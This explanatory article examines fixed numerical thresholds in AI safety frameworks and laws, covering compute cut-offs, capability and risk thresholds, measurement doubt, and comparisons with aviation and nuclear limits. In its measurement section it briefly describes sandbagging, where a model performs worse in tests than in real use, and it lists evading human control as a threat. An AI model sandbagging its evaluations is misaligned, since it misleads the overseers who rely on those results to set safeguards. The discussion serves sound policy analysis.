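# Fixed numerical thresholds in AI safety frameworks and borderline cases

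## Thresholds in AI safety frameworks and how doubtful cases arise

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which capabilities or risks of its models trigger which safeguards. A threshold is the level at which the obligations change. Some thresholds are numbers, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and others are descriptions, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Critics call exact thresholds arbitrary because a model just above one hardly differs from a model just below it. Developers have sometimes been unable to tell whether a model had crossed their own thresholds.

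The research organisation METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which had thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

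### From threat to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of how these policies work. Its second version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Setting a threshold begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these conditions in the 2025 version of its framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and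 AI self-improvement.

OpenAI then sets two thresholds for each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can carry out the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human help.

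OpenAI's staff test a model during development and before release, and try to draw out its full ability. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards the model needs. Senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

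The last two steps contain a second threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers, distinguishes the level of capability that could enable extreme harm from the level of remaining risk at which a developer may release the model with its safeguards on. Doubt can arise at either threshold. For example, a model may clearly be able to help a novice cause such harm, while nobody can tell whether the filters on its answers reduce the risk enough.

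### Four types of threshold

Whoever sets a threshold has to choose what to measure, and the quantities closest to harm tend to be the hardest to measure.

A compute threshold counts the floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives both as examples of compute used as a proxy. Training compute is easy to obtain but only indirectly related to harm. Models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable. However, better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and a large model may have only harmless abilities, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety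 Frameworks* (2025) points out. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it runs, which a training-compute threshold does not count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the compute used to run models has grown in relative importance. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The respondents disagreed about what compute thresholds are good for, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

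At the other extreme, risk thresholds limit the probability and size of harm, which is what people care about. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records and know how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable records, and the Frontier Model Forum believes that the probability and size of harm from AI cannot yet be estimated reliably.

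Capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, fall in between and are the most common type in the frameworks. A developer can test whether a model gives usable laboratory advice more easily than it can estimate deaths per year, but the advice is only a proxy for harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds leave out the likelihood and severity of harm and often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit link between that definition and the capability thresholds.

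Meta's framework is the usual example of an outcome-based threshold. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It then lists scenarios that could lead to that outcome and asks whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. This ties the assessment more closely to harm than a list of abilities does, and it doesn't require estimating a probability. But the assessor has to judge a whole scenario, including what the attackers could have done with other tools.

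The same model can cross one type of threshold but not another. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale". A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, even if both companies agree on every test result.

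### Measurement uncertainty and vagueness

There can be two different reasons for doubt about whether a given model has crossed a given threshold. Measurement uncertainty means not knowing where the model lies on a scale, and better tests can reduce it. Vagueness means that a term such as "significantly" or "meaningful uplift" has no sharp boundary, and testing cannot remove it.

A hypothetical trial of OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" shows how doubt can arise from both imprecise measurement and a vague threshold. A developer gives 100 novices the tools available in 2021 and another 100 the same tools plus the model. All of them attempt a harmless laboratory procedure as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Ten succeed with the old tools alone and sixteen with the model. The observed gain is 6 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs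 from about −3 to +15. The model may be useless to novices, or it may more than double their success rate. With 10,000 people in each group and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly 5 to 7 points. The developer would then know fairly well how much the model helps, but recruiting more novices would not settle whether 6 points is "meaningful".

Sample size is only part of the measurement problem. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) borrows two terms from the social sciences. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is whether it captures what it is meant to capture. The larger trial improves reliability, but it does not make the measurement valid if the harmless procedure is a poor stand-in. A model may also perform worse in tests than in real use, which developers call sandbagging.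 If better testing cannot overcome this, OpenAI's framework allows the company to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its framework, wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them. Anthropic attributed this to the immature science of evaluation, but measurement uncertainty is probably only part of the problem, because the thresholds themselves can be vague. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces one from version 2.2, the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Even with a perfect test, someone would still have had to decide how much help is significant.

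A vague term still leaves many clear cases, and better tests can show that a model is one of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evaluations had led the company to think that its Astra model reached the Critical cyber threshold. The company had previously thought only that it might. The threshold's definition includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems. If a model can do this to enough systems, evaluators can tell that it meets this condition without defining "many" exactly.

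Some cases are doubtful because the framework omits a detail. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), developers often fail to specify whether they judge a model's ability to automate an attack with a novice or an expert using it. Adding a sentence to the framework would settle this, which more testing cannot do.

### The sorites argument

Vagueness also produces the sorites puzzle. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. The same reasoning applies to a capability scale, such as the number of percentage points a model adds to novices' success rate.

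1. A model that adds 0 points gives no meaningful assistance.
2. If a model that adds some number of points gives no meaningful assistance, then a model that adds one tenth of a point more gives none either.
3. So a model that adds 0.1 points gives no meaningful assistance, and by the same step neither does one that adds 0.2, and so on.
4. After 800 such steps, a model that adds 80 points gives no meaningful assistance.

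The conclusion is absurd, since it means that a model that took novices from 10 successes in 100 to 90 would fall short of OpenAI's High threshold. The logic is elementary and nobody disputes line 1, so line 2 seems to be the mistake. But denying line 2 seems to imply that somewhere on the scale a single tenth of a point turns trivial help into meaningful help, and no one can say where. The argument also works in reverse. If we start from a gain of 80 points and remove a tenth at a time, we conclude that a model with no effect gives meaningful assistance. The argument therefore supports neither lax thresholds nor strict ones. Philosophers disagree about where it goes wrong, and their theories lead to different advice about models near a threshold.

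Developers face a practical problem similar to the sorites paradox. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". Suppose a developer compares each new model with those already on the market and accepts any gain of up to 2 points. After ten models, novices may have gained 20 points, although no single release exceeded the limit. This happens because the baseline moves, not because a term is vague. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, prevents the problem because the tenth model then counts as adding 20 points. The sorites paradox remains even though its baseline is fixed from the start.

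### Rules, standards and the word "arbitrary"

A developer could remove the vagueness by replacing "meaningful" with a number, say 6 percentage points. Line 2 of the sorites would then be false by stipulation, at a known point. Lawyers would call this replacing a standard with a rule. A rule fixes its content in advance ("55 mph"), while a standard leaves the content to judgement at the time ("drive reasonably"). A rule is easy to apply and check, but it gives wrong results in cases its author did not foresee. A standard can fit the case, but the result depends heavily on who judges. Under most safety frameworks the developer itself judges, and Schuett and colleagues found wide concern among their respondents about conflicts of interest. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. A rule also does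 not remove measurement uncertainty. With the threshold at 6 points, even the trial with 10,000 novices in each group, with its interval of 5 to 7, would leave it unclear whether the model is above or below the threshold.

The number also invites the charge that it is arbitrary, a word that people use for three separate complaints.

One objection is that there is no good reason to have thresholds at all. Some respondents to a survey by Schuett and colleagues doubted that thresholds are a suitable tool for governing advanced AI, because the relevant quantities are so hard to measure. They raised this doubt themselves, as the survey did not ask about it directly. The Frontier Model Forum disagrees, holding that safety decisions become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance.

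Someone can accept the need for a line and still object that there is no reason to draw it at 6 points rather than 6.1. Critics of AI frameworks usually raise a coarser version of this objection. Kasirzadeh asks why a catastrophe should begin at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and Anterola and colleagues write that companies have set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". Evidence about threats and costs might well settle a choice between numbers that differ tenfold, but it is much less likely to settle one between 6 and 6.1. A developer could therefore answer Kasirzadeh in full and still face the finer objection.

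The remaining objection is that fixed thresholds treat nearly identical cases very differently. If one developer trains a model with 1 per cent less than 10²⁵ FLOP and another uses 1 per cent more, the European presumption of systemic risk applies only to the second model. This objection would hold even if there were an excellent reason to set the threshold at exactly 10²⁵. It is weak if crossing the threshold only brings a few more tests, but much stronger at OpenAI's Critical level, where crossing can mean halting development.

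## Training compute and company revenue as legal cut-offs

The EU AI Act by default puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in a stricter category. A provider can argue that its model does not belong there, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. American legislators have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and combined it with a test of the company's revenue or spending.

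### The European presumption

Under the Act as amended to July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, so the number is only evidence of how the model compares with the best models of the day.

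A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers of open-source models that cross the threshold lose an exemption from some transparency duties. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

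A provider that thinks its model is too weak for the category can argue this in its notification, using benchmark results, forecasts of the finished model's performance and details of its design. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider should find it easier to argue for excluding a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ than one at 5 × 10²⁵ with the same test results. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides and, if it accepts the arguments, end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

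The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *Annex XIII* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

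A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore end up with the same duties as one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing the threshold shifts the burden of proof from the Commission, which would have to show that the model is strong, to the provider, which must show that it is weak.

### Compute and money in American law

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. In the codified text published by Counsel Stack, a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its developer counts as "large" if the company and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. In *United States*, an overview of the new rules, the lawyer Tam writes that the New York law takes effect in January 2027 and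 that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue has little to do with what a model can do. If two companies train identical models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and one earned $510 million last year while the other earned $490 million, only the first must publish a framework. A laboratory funded by investors may have no revenue at all and so be exempt. The test also takes effect late, since a company whose revenue passes $500 million in February does not count as large until the following January. But the test does include affiliates' revenue, which stops a rich group from avoiding the law by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

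Congress had not passed a comparable law by the end of November 2026, but its members had proposed other tests. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June used California's two numbers, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In July they replaced the revenue test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A very large developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

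The spending test targets companies that build expensive models before they sell much. But the bill requires both conditions, so a company with no revenue would escape the higher tiers however much it spent. A framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 avoids this problem. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers of very large models with either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

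Three representatives released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, but their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no compute or revenue figure. Trahan was also reworking the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists changes concerning state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new models, but none to the numbers that determine coverage.

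The laws and bills also differ in who may change the numbers. The Commission must amend the European threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but require Congress to approve it.

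| Law or bill | Training compute | Company test | Who can change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | The Commission, in either direction |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The state legislature |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ | None | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

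The FRONTIER Act lets the official raise the thresholds but not lower them, which conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The official must set thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and must account for more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm let developers build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, which the official could not set.

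### The reasons for the numbers

Legislators and their advisers have given clearer reasons for measuring compute than for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as the threshold. The European Commission values compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. Compute is also known earlier than the results of any test on a finished model, because developers allocate it before training starts. The Act's drafters gave this early allocation as a reason in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

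The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the number an "initial threshold", which the Commission was expected to adjust and supplement with benchmarks. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte said that his US bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". An expert group that advised California's governor in 2025 considered compute the most attractive measure of a model's cost, but thought it worked best combined with other measures. The group was sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a company. These reasons all favour a high number, but they would support 2 × 10²⁶ just as well as 10²⁶.

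The Commission did explain how it chose a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. It considers a model probably general-purpose if its training used more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act associates generality with models of at least a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations, a nearly ninefold difference. Such evidence can justify an order of magnitude, within which a round power of ten is a convenient choice. The Commission also allows exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

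### Counting operations

As a general rule, a provider in the EU must count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count. The compute used to train a larger "parent" model is also excluded when the developer transfers that model's abilities to a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

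The guidelines describe two methods of estimation. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The other starts from the model's design. For many language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10 per cent below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

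However, the European Commission allows an error of 30 per cent of the reported estimate. In this case that is 2.7 × 10²⁴, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold, from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The same uncertainty applies to any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵.

Errors of this size are easy to make. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, for three weeks. If the chips achieved half their peak speed, the total is about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If they achieved 60 per cent, it is about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and the model is over the threshold.

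The guidelines settle this doubt by basing notification on the estimate itself, not the top of the range. A provider with an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ need not notify, but it must watch its compute use throughout the model's life. Another 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations of fine-tuning would bring the estimate to 1.01 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A provider with two defensible estimates has a reason to prefer the lower one. The Commission tries to limit this by asking for the provider's "best judgement" and a record of its assumptions and uncertainties.

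Better records of chip use would reduce the measurement uncertainty, but it would still be unclear whether a novel training activity "contributed" to a model's capabilities. The Commission accepts that it cannot list every activity that counts. A similar question arises when one company modifies another's model. The EU treats the modifying company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. California adds the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies, but the wording leaves it unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another's model must include the original run.

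### What compute catches and misses

A proxy is over-inclusive if it catches cases that do not matter and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Two models from 2024 show how a compute threshold can make one of these errors. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat the Meta model on most tasks. The threshold therefore missed V3 if both models had high-impact capabilities, or wrongly caught Llama if neither did.

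Training compute can also be a poor guide to which of a company's models is more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, and had applied it to a smaller base model. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

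Reinforcement learning and inference, the running of a finished model, both weaken training compute as a proxy for capability. Reinforcement learning changes how much capability each operation adds. The EU and California both count it towards the total, so a developer cannot escape the threshold by moving compute to reinforcement learning. Most inference compute is not counted.

Distillation leaves a further gap, because a small model can acquire much of a large model's ability without the large model's training compute counting toward the small model's total. New York's RAISE bill, as first introduced, addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, according to the text published by the State Senate.

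As the industry grows, the threshold covers more models that are not among the most advanced. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months. The legal category requires a model to be among the most advanced, and few of these can be. The other providers would have to meet the category's duties until they persuaded the Commission that their models did not belong in it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text.

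The same dispute arose over federal legislation in October. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill written by Anthropic because it defined frontier models by 10²⁵ operations and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection is strong if compute alone decides who is covered, but much weaker if the bill keeps the financial test from Anthropic's June framework, since few start-ups earn $500 million or spend $1 billion a year on AI research.

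### Compute as a first filter

Researchers had argued about these weaknesses before most of the laws existed. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models had overtaken much larger ones within a year or so, and developers could improve a model after training with little extra compute, so a fixed threshold would soon be wrong. If governments used compute at all, she wanted them to update the thresholds as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

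Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy and should not decide which safeguards a model needs. But it tends to rise with capability, and regulators can measure it cheaply, verify it externally and know it before training ends. They concluded that it was the best available first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

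Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after a model exceeds the threshold. If the consequence is closer scrutiny, the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake loses some time and money. Heim and Koessler's defence works well for such errors, but less well for a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because it may never be examined. The European Commission's power to designate models partly addresses this problem, although the Commission must first learn that the model deserves attention. California's definition of a frontier model includes no equivalent power.

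Later events have supported Hooker's prediction that fixed numbers would quickly become outdated, but governments have kept using compute thresholds. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in late 2024. Some valued compute thresholds because outsiders can verify them, while others warned that developers can game them and that the thresholds soon stop working.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, rather than by a fixed number. This definition changes as the field advances, as Hooker wanted. But while a developer can calculate its planned compute before training starts, it cannot know how its model will compare with those its rivals are about to release.

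## Thresholds stated in deaths, dollars and probabilities

Training compute is only loosely related to harm, so some laws and safety frameworks also put numbers on the harm they aim to prevent. Most of these figures describe how bad an outcome would be, but not how likely it must be before a developer has to act. Aviation and nuclear regulators also limit the probability of harm, and several groups of researchers have tried to work out how AI developers could do the same.

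### The harm figures in use

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Risks from publicly accessible information do not count, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York adopted the same definition when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

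Some developers have published figures of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes those of OpenAI and xAI.

| Law or developer | People | Money | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| xAI | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | None |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |

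None of these definitions contains a numerical probability. The laws require some judgement of likelihood, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of 60 deaths is "material". An earlier version of New York's bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A 1 per cent chance would presumably have failed that test. Terms such as "material" and "serious injury" therefore leave borderline cases, even though the figure of 50 is exact.

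An earlier version of SB 53, summarised in an analysis for the California Assembly, required more than 100 casualties but had the same $1 billion limit. If legislators considered the two limits equally bad, they equated each casualty with $10 million in the earlier version and $20 million in the final one. For OpenAI, the equivalent is $100 million if we take, for example, 2,000 people and $200 billion. The two limits don't have to be equally bad, but differences this large suggest that nobody derived them from a shared view of how to weigh lives against money.

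California's definition determines which risks a large developer's framework must address, so the choice between 50 and 100 deaths matters less than it would if crossing the line halted a model's development. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but sets no common level of capability at which all developers must act. The gap between the legal and company figures may have more practical effect. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the legal definition but fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so capability thresholds designed around thousands of deaths could fail to cover it.

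### Adding a probability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points. Whoever sets X and Y must also decide which scenarios count, over what period, and compared with what baseline. A period of one year would suit company planning, but a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon. The limit should also apply to the absolute increase in risk rather than the relative one, since a 5 per cent rise in fatal heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in fatal shark attacks.

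Koessler and her co-authors call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they limit harm itself rather than a proxy for it. A dangerous capability may cause little harm if criminals cannot access the model or if defences improve. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for different dangers. Without a common unit, a company might spend heavily to prevent one expected death a year from cyberattacks while accepting a hundred from biological weapons. A company that sets its limit before estimating the risk will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable.

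However, estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The developer first chooses an acceptable level of risk. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, and uses it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level. After that, it mainly tests for that capability. They think the risk threshold should inform the capability threshold but not determine it.

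Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. It expects five groups of novices to attempt one each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The limit then allows each group's chance to rise by 2 in 100,000, to 3 in 100,000. The model reaches the capability threshold when it triples a group's chance of success.

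With 50 groups instead of five, the limit would allow each group's chance to rise by only 2 in a million, an increase of a fifth. In the hypothetical trial from the first section, the model raised novices' success rate from 10 to 16 per cent, a 60 per cent increase. If the same proportional gain applied to real attacks, the model would be below the threshold with five groups and above it with 50. Further laboratory trials would not resolve this, because they would not show how many attackers there are.

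The calculation gives the developer a reason to set the capability threshold at triple rather than double, but that reason depends on the original limit of 1 in 10,000, which someone still has to choose.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators chose their limits

In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The usual derivation starts from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Engineers then assumed that an aircraft could have about 100 different catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. The accident rate came from data, but the figure of 100 was a convenient assumption, and assuming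 50 would have given a limit of two in a billion.

British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two such limits, operators whose risk lies between them must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The exact position of each limit therefore matters less, because an operator just below the upper one still has to reduce its risk.

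Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. Some look at risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Others look at industries with similar benefits, as American nuclear regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. A few, notably in shipping, have carried out systematic cost-benefit analyses. But most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

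Copying may explain why many regulators use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some limits are also chosen partly for convenience. The American space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. To simplify licensing, it replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, although the old limits add up to only 90. Evidence and comparison can support a rough level of risk in these industries, but habit or rounding often determines the exact figure.

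At the AI Action Summit, experts from AI companies and public bodies discussed these precedents with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants doubted that frontier AI could have similar limits, because there is a lack of past incidents, the systems are new and constantly changing, and each model has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. There was some disagreement, because the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

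This reply works better for choosing a limit than for checking whether a model meets it. Regulators could choose a limit for nuclear power by comparing it with coal, even without a long record of nuclear accidents. Engineers could show that a particular reactor met the limit by studying its pumps and valves, but the harm from an AI model depends largely on what its users decide to do. A comparison like the one with coal may also be hard to make for AI. Koessler and colleagues suspect that no other industry offers comparable benefits, in which case regulators would need the cost-benefit analysis that most of them have avoided.

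### Turning company wording into a common floor

Anterola and colleagues attempted a calculation of this kind in July 2026. They wanted to turn the wording of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks into common minimum thresholds that auditors could check and companies could make stricter. The companies' existing cyber thresholds were uneven. Anthropic had left its own undecided in one version of its framework and later dropped the category.

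They first express the risk from cyberattacks in money. For each type of attack, they calculate:

added harm = extra attacks × chance of success × damage per success

They assume that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage a year and divide this among ten types of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, with 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million in damage per successful attack. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10 per cent more attempts, or 5,000, of which 60 per cent would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, it comes to $67.9 billion.

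Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion in California's law as a benchmark for restrictions on access. To meet it, the restrictions would have to reduce this harm to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 per cent, of its level with public access. The comparison is rough, because California's figure applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small attacks.

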